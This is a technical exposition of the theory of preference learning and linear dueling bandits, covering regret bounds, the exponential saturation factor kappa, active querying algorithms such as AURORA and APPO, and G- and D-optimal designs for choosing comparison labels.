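When all the pairs come from a poor starting model, no method can avoid an exponential factor in the number of labels it needs in the worst case. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, consider a starting policy that gives one answer almost all the time and a target policy that spreads its probability nearly evenly over d answers. Most sampled pairs then contain the same answer twice, so their labels carry no information. For any method that learns from n such labels, the worst-case divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least of order C/n, up to a cap of order 1/d². C is about e^R, where R measures how far the starting policy's log-probabilities are from the target's. This factor multiplies the number of labels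 needed by about 150 at R = 5 and about 22,000 at R = 10.

Later papers extend the fast rates to other penalties and to longer tasks. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) swaps the two policies in the divergence, so that the penalty averages over the reference policy's answers. Earlier proof techniques tended to require coverage of every policy under this penalty, because its curvature can depend on the probability of π_ref's least likely answers. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) treats tasks with many steps. It also drops the assumption, made by Zhao and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, that the data come from π_ref. Its coverage coefficient compares the best regularised policy with whatever policy produced the data, which is the comparison needed when another model wrote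 the answers in the dataset.

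## Regret bounds for linear dueling bandits

A learner that chooses its own queries does not have to rely on someone else's data to cover the right options. In a dueling bandit, however, each query adds regret if either option it compares is worse than the best one available. For rewards that are linear in d features, the standard algorithms keep regret, averaged over the two options in each query and summed over T rounds, to about d√T, or about √(dT) if each round offers only a few options. These rates omit constants that can be very large.

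### A duel as a logistic bandit

In a logistic bandit, the learner picks a vector z in each round and sees a yes with probability σ(z·θ*). A duel between options with features x and y has the same form, where z = x − y and a win for the first option counts as a yes. Saha and Gopalan therefore reuse the estimation theory of logistic bandits, including the MLE, the design matrix V and the error bars.

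The logistic bandit rule for choosing z does not carry over to dueling bandits. A logistic bandit learner maximizes the chance of a yes, so it looks for the z with the largest z·θ*. On the wine-stain prompt, that means showing A, the best answer, against C, the worst. That pair has an average regret of 1, whereas A against itself has no regret but only a 50% chance of a yes. Because both options count towards regret, a dueling learner needs a rule that moves both towards the best one while still choosing informative pairs.

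### The Maximum-Informative-Pair algorithm

Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, MaxInP, works by elimination. All feature vectors and θ* have length at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds 2. The algorithm multiplies an uncertainty width by a factor β to get an error bar.

1. For the first t₀ rounds, show two random options from those on offer. This warm-up has to be long enough for every eigenvalue of V to reach 1, which means that the queries have tested every direction at least a little.
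2. In each later round, fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood to all the answers so far.
3. Keep the options that may still be best. Option x stays if (x − y)·θ̂ + β·width(x − y) is positive for every other option y, so that x could plausibly beat each of them.
4. Among the options that remain, show the pair with the largest width. If only one remains, show it twice.

The four labelled queries from the wine-stain example gave θ̂ = (1.10, 0) and a width of 0.49 for one useful step. With β = 3, B trails A by 1.10 with an error bar of 1.48, and C trails A by 2.20 with an error bar of 2.96. Both gaps are smaller than their error bars, so all three answers remain candidates, and the algorithm shows A and C, the most uncertain pair. If A wins, the fitted weight rises to about 1.3 and the error bar for one step falls to 1.05. The algorithm then eliminates B and C, and the next user with this prompt sees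 A twice. On the prompt about mixing cleaning products, the error bar is still above 9, so both answers remain candidates. The first user who asks about it supplies the missing comparison, but also sees the dangerous answer next to the safe one.

The warm-up can be long. In the theorem, t₀ grows like d/λ², where λ measures how much random difference vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. If the features are spread evenly over the unit sphere, λ is 2/d and t₀ grows like d³. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) dropped the warm-up in their simulations for *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* and instead started V with 0.001 on its diagonal, which made no substantial difference.

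### Deriving the d√T bound

The proof bounds the regret of each round by a width, and then shows that the widths can't stay large.

It starts with a confidence ellipsoid. The lemma for fixed datasets treated the queries as given, but here earlier answers influence later queries. The argument still works because the learner commits to z before it sees the answer. Given everything that happened before a round, the rater noise in that round still has mean zero, and this is enough to control the sum of the noise over all rounds. The cost is an extra logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round after the warm-up,

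√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ β, where β = (κ/2) √( (d/2) ln(1 + 2T/d) + ln(1/δ) ).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in any fitted gap is then at most β times its width. (The usual analysis of the MLE in bandits of this type contained a gap, which Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, closed with a theorem from topology.)

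In a round that displays x and y, the best option x* always survives step 3, because its true lead over any other option is at least zero, and its fitted lead plus the error bar is at least its true lead. Since x also survived, the fitted lead of x* over x is less than β·width(x* − x). The true lead exceeds the fitted lead by at most β·width(x* − x), so x is worse than x* by at most 2β·width(x* − x).

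The learner can't compute this width because x* is unknown. But x* and x are both survivors, and the algorithm showed the pair of survivors with the largest width. So width(x* − x) is at most w = width(x − y), which the learner can compute. The same argument applies to y, so the average regret of the round is at most 2βw.

The remaining step is to add up the widths. If there is one feature and every difference vector has length 1, V counts the queries, and the squared widths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Over 10,000 rounds they sum to only 9.8, because each query makes the next one less uncertain. The elliptical potential lemma extends this to d features: the sum of squared widths is of order d ln T however the learner chooses its queries.

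The proof follows the determinant of V. Adding a query with difference vector z and width w changes it by

det(V + z zᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + w²),

so a query with a large width makes the determinant grow a lot. After the warm-up, the determinant is at least 1, since every eigenvalue is. It also has a ceiling. Each z has length at most 2 and so adds at most 4 to the sum of the eigenvalues, which after T rounds is at most 4T. For a given sum, the product is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal, so det(V) ≤ (4T/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

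Σ ln(1 + w²) ≤ d ln(4T/d).

After the warm-up, every width w is at most 2, so w² is at most 2.5 ln(1 + w²). The squared widths therefore sum to at most 2.5 d ln(4T/d).

Regret depends on the widths themselves, not on their squares. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again, the sum of T widths is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. So, leaving aside the warm-up,

regret ≤ 2β √( 2.5 d T ln(4T/d) ).

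The multiplier β is of order κ√d and the square root is of order √(dT), both up to logarithms. Their product is κd√T.

### What the notation leaves out

For d = 10 and T = 10,000, d√T is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Multiplying by κ, which is about 9.5 for gaps up to 2, gives 9,500. With δ = 0.05 and all the constants and logarithms included, the bound is about 88,000, or 72,000 with the slightly smaller constants that Saha and Gopalan give. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 2 per round, or 20,000 in total. The bound falls below 2 per round only after a few hundred thousand rounds.

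This is because the error bars shrink slowly. For these numbers, β is 30.5, so after n comparisons in the direction of a difference vector of length 1, the error bar is 30.5/√n. The true gap for such a vector is at most 1, and the error bar takes about 930 comparisons to fall below that. Doing this for ten directions would take 9,300 of the 10,000 rounds, and until then the algorithm has little basis for discarding anything.

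Even 9.5 understates κ, because Saha and Gopalan take the flattest slope of σ over all weights within distance 1 of θ*. This allows gaps of up to 4, where κ is about 57. Some later algorithms, including the one in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, keep κ out of the term that grows with √T. The √T rate still implies that four times as many rounds bring only about twice the regret.

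### Few options or many

One of the two factors of √d comes from the confidence ellipsoid, which controls the error in every direction at once. In a round with K options, only K(K − 1)/2 difference vectors matter. For a single difference vector z fixed in advance and independent answers, the error is at most (3κ/2)√(ln(3/δ)) times the width, with no d in the multiplier. Covering every pair in every round adds only a term of order ln(TK) under the root. This sharper bound doesn't apply to MaxInP, because earlier answers determine which pairs enter its dataset.

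Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, restores the independence by sorting its comparisons into about log₂ T bins. Every round begins at stage 1 with all the options, and stage s fits θ̂ using only the comparisons in bin s. If some pair of remaining options has an error bar above 2^(−s), the learner shows that pair and adds the answer to bin s. Otherwise it drops every option that trails the leader by more than 2^(−s) and moves to stage s + 1. Once all the error bars are below 1/√T, it shows the option with the highest fitted reward and the rival with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating that option, and it doesn't add the answer to any bin.

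The sharper bound applies because whether a comparison enters bin s depends on widths in that bin and answers in earlier bins, but never on answers in bin s. An option still present at stage s loses at most 4/2^s. Every comparison in the bin had an error bar above 2^(−s), and the elliptical potential lemma limits the number of such comparisons. Adding up the bins gives regret of order κ√(dT log K), up to logarithms in T. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and K = 50, this is about 630 before κ and the other logarithms, compared with 1,000 for MaxInP.

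The sharper bound requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to be at least 8κ⁴(d² + ln(3/δ)) after the warm-up. For d = 10, κ = 9.5 and δ = 0.05, this is almost 7 million. Each random query adds at most 4 to the sum of the ten eigenvalues, so the warm-up takes at least 17 million rounds. Saha and Gopalan report that MaxInP often did better than the staged algorithm in their simulations, but fell behind as the number of features grew.

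Saha and Gopalan prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT), using a reduction from bandits with numerical rewards. If the rewards have Gumbel noise, a bandit learner can simulate a duel by trying both options in turn and noting which reward was higher. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so the winner follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Any dueling algorithm therefore gives a bandit algorithm with twice as many rounds and twice the regret, so the known lower bound for linear bandits also applies to linear dueling bandits.

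Li and colleagues prove a larger lower bound, of order d√T. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of options. In the larger bound, every vector in the unit ball is available in every round. A finite set needs exponentially many points in d to approximate the ball well, and when K = 2^d, the staged algorithm's √(dT log K) is also of order d√T. For ten features, 2^d is about a thousand options, and a search engine choosing among 50 rankings has fewer than that. A language model choosing among all 300-token texts, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^1,400 options, more than 2^d even for d = 4,096.

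Counting only the better of the two chosen options (weak regret) doesn't help in the worst case, because the learner still has to find the best option in each new context. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, prove a lower bound on weak regret of order √(dT) when the features lie in the unit ball. The bound rises to d√T if each feature can range separately from −1 to 1, which allows feature vectors of length up to √d.

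### Other ways of choosing the pair

MaxInP treats its two options alike, whereas CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, chooses them by different rules. To choose the first, it adds random noise to each option's fitted reward, in proportion to the width of that option's own feature vector, and takes the option with the highest total. The second is the option with the largest fitted lead over the first plus an error bar. The guarantee holds even if the noise is almost zero, in which case the first option is simply the one with the highest fitted reward, and all the exploration comes from the optimistic choice of the second.

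The paper's abstract gives CoLSTIM's regret as √(dT), but the bound in the main theorem is d√T. The smaller rate requires an extra condition, essentially that the smallest eigenvalue of V keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. To meet this condition, users' contexts would have to vary enough to keep testing every direction even after the learner has settled on good options. A staged version achieves √(dT log K) without it.

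Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of error bars. The learner updates a probability distribution over θ after each answer, draws two weight vectors from it independently, and shows the best option under each. While θ is uncertain, the two options often differ, so the comparison is informative. As the distribution narrows, both draws lead to the option that is actually best, and regret stops accumulating. The learner doesn't have to list the surviving options or compare all pairs, so the method also works when the options form a continuum.

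Li and colleagues prove a d√T regret bound for FGTS.CDB, a modified version of Thompson sampling. The modification comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which found that standard Thompson sampling does not favour optimistic models strongly enough in the worst case. The modified version gives extra probability to weights under which the best available reward in past rounds would have been high. For duels, Li and colleagues measure that reward relative to the option selected using the other draw. Because the two draws are independent given the past, this removes cross terms that would otherwise block the proof.

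Their theorem gives explicit constants. Its bound depends on the reward scale through a factor of e^B, which is milder than κ and is about 2.7 when B = 1. But the bound also has a factor of 10 and a logarithmic term, so with a uniform prior, d = 10 and T = 10,000, it is about 260,000, which again exceeds the largest possible regret.

Di and colleagues' algorithm, VACDB, makes use of the fact that some answers are noisier than others. If the first option wins with probability p, the answer has variance σ² = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when the options are evenly matched and close to zero when one is almost certain to win. VACDB works in stages like Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, but gives less weight to the comparisons with the largest widths and adapts its error bars to the estimated variance. Its regret is of order d√(Σσ²) + d, where the sum runs over all rounds, so it would be of order d if every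 answer were certain.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, that saving is temporary, because a learner with low regret shows pairs in which both options are nearly as good as the best. Their rewards are then nearly equal, and the variance is close to 1/4. As T grows, Σσ² therefore approaches T/4 for any learner whose regret per round goes to zero, and the bound returns to about half of d√T. Low variance can still help in the early rounds, when the two options in a pair have unequal rewards.

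| Algorithm | How it picks the pair | Regret, up to κ and logarithms in T | Value for d = 10, T = 10,000, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Most uncertain pair among options that may be best | d√T | 1,000 |
| Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel | Any pair too uncertain for its stage | √(dT log K) | 630 |
| CoLSTIM | Randomised favourite and its toughest rival | d√T | 1,000 |
| FGTS.CDB | Favourites of two random draws | d√T | 1,000 |
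| VACDB | Staged, with weights and variance-based error bars | d√(Σσ²) + d | at most 510 |

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the variance-aware approach to rewards represented by a neural network, exploring only through the network's last layer. Its regret bound is of order d√(Σσ²) + √(dT), with either confidence bounds or Thompson sampling. The second term remains even if every answer is certain. The proof needs a network whose width grows like T⁶, down from T¹⁴ in earlier work, but for 10,000 rounds that is still 10²⁴ units.

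The differences between these algorithms are clearer in simulations than in their regret bounds. With 50 options and ten features, Bengs and colleagues found that CoLSTIM had the lowest regret in every setting where they gave it the right noise distribution, while MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. CoLSTIM also took about 7 seconds in total to choose its pairs, while MaxInP took more than 150 because it has to consider up to 1,225 pairs per round. Saha and Gopalan had found MaxInP clearly better than three other methods, but two of those ignored the features in the linear tests. Bengs and colleagues also set MaxInP's multiplier by a simple formula instead of tuning it, and a multiplier that is too large makes the algorithm explore almost without regard to reward.

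Li and colleagues tuned their baselines, choosing the best of four values for each. Over 2,500 rounds with 32 options, FGTS.CDB still had much lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM. It also did well without the feel-good term, so that term, which the proof depends on, made little difference in practice. All these experiments used simulated answers from a known model.

### Asking only when uncertain

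All the algorithms above collect a preference label in every round, even when they can already predict it. Two others skip the label when their estimates already identify the best option. Their bounds on regret and on the number of labels both depend on Δ, the smallest gap between the best option and any worse one across all contexts.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* does this with an algorithm called AURORA. AURORA keeps every reward function in a chosen class that agrees closely enough with its own running predictions on the queries asked so far. An option is a candidate if at least one of these functions ranks it first. If there is only one candidate, the learner shows it; otherwise it asks for a comparison. The algorithm uses at most about min{T, d²/Δ²} labels and has regret of order min{√T, d/Δ}. Here d is the eluder dimension, roughly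 the length of the longest series of queries in which functions that agree on all the earlier queries can still disagree on the next. For linear rewards, d is about the number of features.

AURORA does not need Δ as an input. At first, it draws pairs uniformly from the candidates, which works well if Δ is large and the candidates soon run out. If its accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold of order √T, a sign that Δ is small, it switches to a rule that favours options with high estimated rewards, and this switch guarantees the √T bound.

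These rates omit their dependence on the number of options, A. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, restate them as A²d/Δ for regret and A³d²/Δ² for labels. With 50 options, A³ is 125,000. Their own algorithm, APPO, is for linear rewards, and its bounds don't contain these powers of A. In each round, APPO picks a baseline option uniformly at random, then finds the option with the largest optimistic estimate of its lead over the baseline. If the width of this pair is at most a threshold Γ, APPO shows the pair without asking for a comparison. Otherwise it redraws the non-baseline option from a gradually improving policy, asks for a comparison, and updates the policy.

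When the learner doesn't ask a question, its chosen option can fall short of the best by at most 2βΓ, because the choice was optimistic and the error bar is at most βΓ. Every worse option falls short by at least Δ, so if 2βΓ is less than Δ, the chosen option must be the best one and the round adds no regret. Since β is of order √d, the threshold Γ must be about Δ/√d.

By the elliptical potential lemma, the squared widths of the questions sum to about d. Each squared width is above Γ², so the algorithm asks at most about d/Γ² = d²/Δ² questions, up to logarithms. Regret accumulates only in the rounds with questions. By the same calculation as for MaxInP, it is about d times the square root of the number of those rounds, which is d²/Δ, and neither bound grows with T.

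For d = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the rates give 400 labels and regret of 200, however many users arrive. For Δ = 0.1, they give 10,000 labels and regret of 1,000, which is no better than asking in every round when there are 10,000 rounds. In general, the two approaches break even at Δ = d/√T. These figures again ignore κ, which enters through β and multiplies the number of labels by κ², or about 91. With that factor, even Δ = 0.5 requires about 36,000 labels.

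A single context with two almost equally good options also makes Δ tiny, even though confusing the two would do little harm. If contexts vary continuously, two options can be arbitrarily close in value, and Δ is usually zero. Unlike AURORA, APPO must be given Δ in advance, and Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when it is unknown. Overestimating Δ is risky because a learner that assumes 0.5 when the true margin is 0.1 may lose up to 0.5 in a round where it doesn't ask, and it won't correct the mistake as long as it keeps skipping similar questions.

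AURORA's regret counts both options, but APPO's counts only the one the learner selected for high reward. Ji and colleagues justify this by saying that users take the response they prefer and ignore the other. A user who has to read both is worse off, because the other option, the baseline, is random in every round. On the wine-stain prompt, a random choice among A, B and C has a mean reward of 2, so even after the learner has found A, the average regret stays at 0.5 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

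## Why comparisons with large reward gaps teach little

The factor κ multiplies both the error bound for a fixed query distribution and the standard regret bounds for dueling bandits, and it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It comes from saturation, the flattening of σ at large reward gaps. When one answer is much better than the other, nearly every rater picks it, so the choices hardly depend on how much better it is. Unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, one that picks its own pairs can largely avoid the problem, because its two options become more alike as it learns.

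### What one comparison reveals

Suppose raters compare the same two answers many times, and the true reward gap between them is u. A small increase in the gap raises the better answer's win rate by about that increase times the slope σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The slope is 0.25 at a tie, 0.197 at a gap of 1, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Widening the gap from 5 to 6 moves the win rate only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

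Lopsided comparisons are also less noisy, which partly offsets this. The variance of a single choice is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which equals the slope σ′(u). The Fisher information of a choice, which determines how precisely many such choices can estimate the gap, is the squared slope divided by the variance, so it also equals σ′(u). After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is therefore about 1/√(nσ′(u)), and reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100/σ′(u) comparisons.

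| True gap | Win rate of the better answer | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | The same, if raters answer at random 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 490 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 660 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million | 2.8 billion |

The last column applies the correction that Christiano and colleagues used for careless answers. When raters are careless, a choice of the much worse option is probably a mistake, so it gives little information about the size of the reward gap.

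In a linear model, some reward gap helps, because a longer difference vector magnifies the effect of the weights. If an answer's reward is one unknown weight times its number of useful steps, and the true weight is 1, a comparison between answers z steps apart provides information z²σ′(z) about the weight. On the wine-stain prompt, the information is 0.20 for A against B and 0.42 for A against C. It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, then falls to 0.17 at 5 and 0.0045 at 10.

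Saturation does no harm if the learner only needs to know which of the two compared answers is better. It matters when the learner has to rank two good answers that raters have compared only with a third, weak one. If the good answers have rewards of 7 and 5 and the weak one has a reward of 0, the good answers beat it in 99.9% and 99.3% of comparisons. Estimating the difference between the good answers' rewards with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 10,000 comparisons with the weak answer, split equally between the two, but only about 38 direct comparisons.

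### How the flattest slope enters the bounds

The log loss of a query with difference vector z has curvature σ′(z·θ) in the direction of z. Zhu and colleagues derive their bound for a fixed dataset by replacing this curvature with its smallest possible value, σ′(2B) = 1/κ, for every query, even if no pair in the data has a reward gap near 2B.

Going from B = 1 to B = 5 raises κ from 9.5 to 22,000. The same guarantee takes about 5 million times as many labels, since the number of labels is proportional to κ². The Fisher information implies a smaller increase. If every pair has the largest possible gap, the number of labels needed is proportional to κ, so it rises by a factor of about 2,300. The proof is looser because it combines the lowest possible curvature with a bound on rater noise that ignores how predictable lopsided choices are. Curvature and noise variance both equal σ′, so the lowest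 curvature and the highest noise never occur in the same query.

κ enters the regret bounds through the error-bar multiplier β, for the same reason. For some link functions (the functions that turn a reward gap into a win probability), no algorithm can avoid this factor. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) constructs a link whose slope is 1/κ everywhere, including at a tie, and proves that regret must then be of order κd√T. But the logistic function σ has slope 1/4 at a tie, however large B is, so an algorithm can gain by querying near-ties.

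### Local curvature

As with VACDB, any learner with low regret ends up asking about near-ties. Let R be the reward lost in a round, summed over both options (twice the average regret). Neither option is better than the best one, so the gap between them is at most R. If R is below 1, the slope is at least 0.197, whatever the value of B. (If the two options have nearly the same features, the comparison still reveals little.)

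The tools for using this came from logistic bandits. In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier proofs used the steepest slope in one step and the flattest in another, although the two belong to different options. Their analysis weights each observation in the design matrix by its own slope. The learner doesn't know the true slopes, but the second derivative of σ is never larger in magnitude than the first, so the slopes at two gaps a and b differ by at most a factor of e^|a − b|. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) also uses this lemma. If a fitted gap is within 0.5 of the true one, its slope is within a factor of 1.65 of the true slope.

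With these weights, Faury and colleagues first reduced the regret bound from κd√T to √κ·d√T, and then to d√T + κd². In the last bound, κ no longer multiplies the √T term. This makes a large difference in applications such as click prediction, where perhaps one user in a thousand clicks and κ is about 1,000.

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, went further and proved a long-run rate of d√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the slope at the best option, and a matching lower bound. A small slope there reduces regret, because nearby options have almost the same chance of a yes. Saturation instead adds regret in an initial phase, when the learner tries options that almost never get a yes. Abeille and colleagues show that this phase is short for most reasonable sets of options. Earlier algorithms with this rate needed time and memory in each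 round that grew with the number of past rounds. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) removes this growth with a one-pass update.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to duels. Regret in a logistic bandit is lost probability, so errors where the logistic curve is flat add little regret. Regret in a duel is lost reward, which doesn't flatten. A dueling learner is helped instead by both options approaching the best one. The slope at the best option in a logistic bandit then corresponds to the slope when the best option is compared with itself, which is 1/4.

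In the same paper as their lower bound, Di and colleagues use local curvature for linear duels in an algorithm called RCDB-S. For each query, the algorithm adds the error bar to the size of the fitted gap and uses the slope at that larger gap as the query's weight. This is cautious because the true slope is unlikely to be lower. With honest raters, the regret is of order dB^1.5·√T plus a term in κ² that does not grow with √T. If an adversary flips C of the answers, the regret gains a further term dBCκ, because the adversary can see the pair and wait for a saturated one, where a single flipped answer is most misleading.

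### The SI-CDB algorithm

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result without assuming linear rewards. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, works with any class of reward functions that contains the true one. In each round, it takes these steps.

1. Fit a reward function r₁ to all past choices by maximum likelihood, and take the option a that r₁ ranks highest.
2. Collect every reward function in the class whose total log loss is within a set margin of the minimum. With high probability, the true reward function r* is among them.
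3. Over all options b and all collected functions r, maximise 2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a). Call the maximising function r₂.
4. Show a and b, and record which one wins.

Up to a constant, the score in step 3 is the fitted reward of b plus twice the most that a plausible function could raise b's reward relative to a's, compared with the fitted function. On the wine-stain prompt, a fitted weight of 1.10 per useful step gives A, B and C rewards of 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1, so A is the first option. If weights as low as 0.2 are still plausible, A, B and C score 3.3, 4.0 and 4.7 as comparators, and the learner shows A against C. Once the data rule out weights below 0.7, the scores are 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7, and the learner shows A twice.

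The coefficients 2, −1 and −2 make the regret depend only on the pair that raters actually saw. Write a* for the best option. The combination of a* and r* was available in step 3, so it cannot score higher than b and r₂:

2r*(a*) − r₁(a*) − 2r*(a) ≤ 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

The reward lost in the round is R = 2r*(a*) − r*(a) − r*(b). Substituting the inequality, and using the fact that r₁ ranks a at least as high as a*, gives

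R ≤ |error of r₁ on the gap between a and b| + 2 × |error of r₂ on the same gap|.

The unknown best option has dropped out, and the right side contains only errors on a gap that raters have just helped to measure.

The proof then splits the rounds using a threshold u, which the algorithm never uses. In a localized round, both errors are at most u. R is then at most 3u, so the true gap is at most 3u and both estimated gaps are at most 4u. The slope across this range is at least σ′(4u), so a modest error in the gap noticeably worsens the predictions of raters' choices. But r₁ and r₂ both fit the past choices well, which limits how much prediction error can build up. For linear rewards, the localized rounds contribute regret of order d√(BT).

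In every other round, at least one error exceeds u, and the gap may be saturated. For these rounds the proof has to use the flattest slope, and it bounds their number instead, using a localized version of the eluder dimension, the measure in AURORA's bounds. Each of these rounds loses at most 4B.

For linear rewards, the total is

regret = Õ(d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)²),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The second term contains κ². One factor of κ comes from counting the saturated rounds. The other comes from setting u to √σ′(2B), or 0.13 for B = 2, because the bound on the complexity of linear rewards that the proof uses holds only for very small prediction errors.

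With d = 10 and B = 2, and ignoring the hidden factors, the second term is about 1.3 million, and the first catches up with it only when T is about 8 billion. The bound falls below the largest possible loss of 8 per round after about 160,000 rounds, and below κd√T after about 5 million. With B = 5, the first term does not dominate until T is about 3 × 10²¹. So, as far as the proof shows, removing κ from the √T term matters mainly in very long runs. Actual regret may be much lower early on, as in logistic bandits, where the initial phase is often short. The guarantee also assumes that the learner solves the optimisation problems in steps 1 and 3 exactly, which is impractical for a large neural network.

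The proof requires both options to be good, even if only the first matters to the user. If a is already the best option and b is always poor, weak regret is zero, but the reward gap stays large and the choices uninformative.

### Measuring regret by win probability

To avoid the exponential factor, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*) first change what they measure. They focus on language models answering prompts where preferences are nearly unanimous, such as questions with a single correct solution. Their reward range R_max corresponds to 2B.

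The subroutine POPO draws one answer from the current policy and the other from a fixed policy called the sampler. Its regret in each round is the best answer's chance of beating the sampler's answer, minus the current policy's chance of doing so. The data measure win probabilities directly, so no step divides by σ′. POPO adds a term to the DPO objective that rewards policies with a high predicted win rate against the sampler. When the KL penalty is weak enough, POPO's preference regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithms, times a factor for the size of the reward class.

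A policy can have low preference regret and still lose a lot of reward. Suppose the sampler's answer has reward 0, the learned policy's answer 5 and the best answer 10. The learned policy's answer beats the sampler's 99.3% of the time and the best answer beats it 99.995% of the time, so the preference regret is only 0.0066, although the policy loses 5 in reward. Yue and colleagues also measured regret in win probability, but against the best option, which would give a regret of 0.49 here. Preference regret also doesn't measure how bad the sampler's answers are for a user who has to read them.

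Chen and colleagues prove that the reward loss is at most 20R_max times the preference loss whenever the policy's answer has a reward at most 1 higher than the sampler's. The sampler therefore has to be good already. Their full algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the sampler in about R_max stages, using the output of each stage as the next sampler. For example, if the best answer's reward is 8 higher than the sampler's, the best answer wins almost every time. A policy within 20 percentage points of that win rate wins about 80% of its comparisons, so its reward is about 1.4 higher than the old sampler's. Repeating this brings the sampler close to the best answer on most prompts.

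Finding a final policy within ε of the best takes on the order of dR_max⁷/ε² comparisons, again leaving out logarithms and the size of the reward class. This is polynomial in R_max, but R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) for every R_max from 2 to 21. The guarantee covers only the final policy, whereas the bound for SI-CDB covers the reward lost during learning.

The theorem also assumes that win probabilities, not rewards, are linear in known features. With linear rewards, the win probability is σ(z·θ), which is not linear. Chen and colleagues extend the result using a general measure of complexity, but Zhang and colleagues note that such measures can depend on the flattest slope. The factor returns in DEPO, a later method from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). DEPO uses preference regret with linear rewards,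 and its error bars contain an inverse slope of up to about 4e^S, where S is the largest possible reward gap.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a weak opponent may have made training less effective. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model as the rater. One version drew both answers from the current model, and the other drew one from the current model and one from the initial model. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model 87% of the time, but the first had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09. Saturation would produce this pattern, but the first version also gave the learner more data on good answers, which could explain the difference too.

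### Saturated pairs in a fixed dataset

A learner whose queries come from a fixed distribution cannot use any of these remedies. The dueling learner's pairs become informative because it chooses them using estimates that improve over time. With a fixed distribution, the last thousand pairs contain the same share of lopsided comparisons as the first thousand, however much the learner has learned.

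Suppose a strong model writes one answer in each pair and a weak model writes the other, with a typical reward gap of 5. If the difference vectors have the same length, a thousand of these labels carry as much information as 27 labels on near-ties.

If most pairs are close in reward, the learner can still get narrower error bars by weighting each query by the slope at its fitted gap instead of using κ. But the slopes are hardest to estimate at large gaps, where they matter most. In a hundred comparisons at a gap of 5, there is a 51% chance that the better answer wins every time, and then only the assumed limit B keeps the estimate finite.

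## Choosing comparisons when only the final reward model matters

A learner that chooses its own queries can avoid saturated pairs. If every label costs the same and only the final reward model (or the policy built on it) matters, the learner has no reason to show raters good answers. Researchers call this setting pure exploration. The learner has a pool of candidate pairs and must decide how to divide a budget of n labels among them.

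### Designs fixed in advance

A learner that plans from the features alone has to choose the share π(i) of the n labels that each pair i gets. Let V_π = Σ π(i) z_i z_iᵀ. The squared width of pair i is then z_iᵀ V_π⁻¹ z_i / n. Statisticians have two classical criteria for choosing the shares:

- A G-optimal design minimises the largest width, by minimising max_i z_iᵀ V_π⁻¹ z_i.
- A D-optimal design maximises ln det V_π, which gives the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂ the smallest possible volume.

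Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solution, and that the largest z_iᵀ V_π⁻¹ z_i is then d, the number of features. For any shares, the average of z_iᵀ V_π⁻¹ z_i, weighted by π, equals d, so the largest value can't be below d. The value for pair i is also the rate at which ln det V_π grows when that pair gets a larger share. If some pair had a rate above the average, moving labels to it would increase the determinant, so no pair's rate exceeds d when the determinant is at its maximum.

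With n labels, every pair in the pool therefore has a width of at most √(d/n). For the earlier pool with difference vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1), where d = 2, this bound is 0.71 at n = 4, which is the width that two labels of each kind produced.

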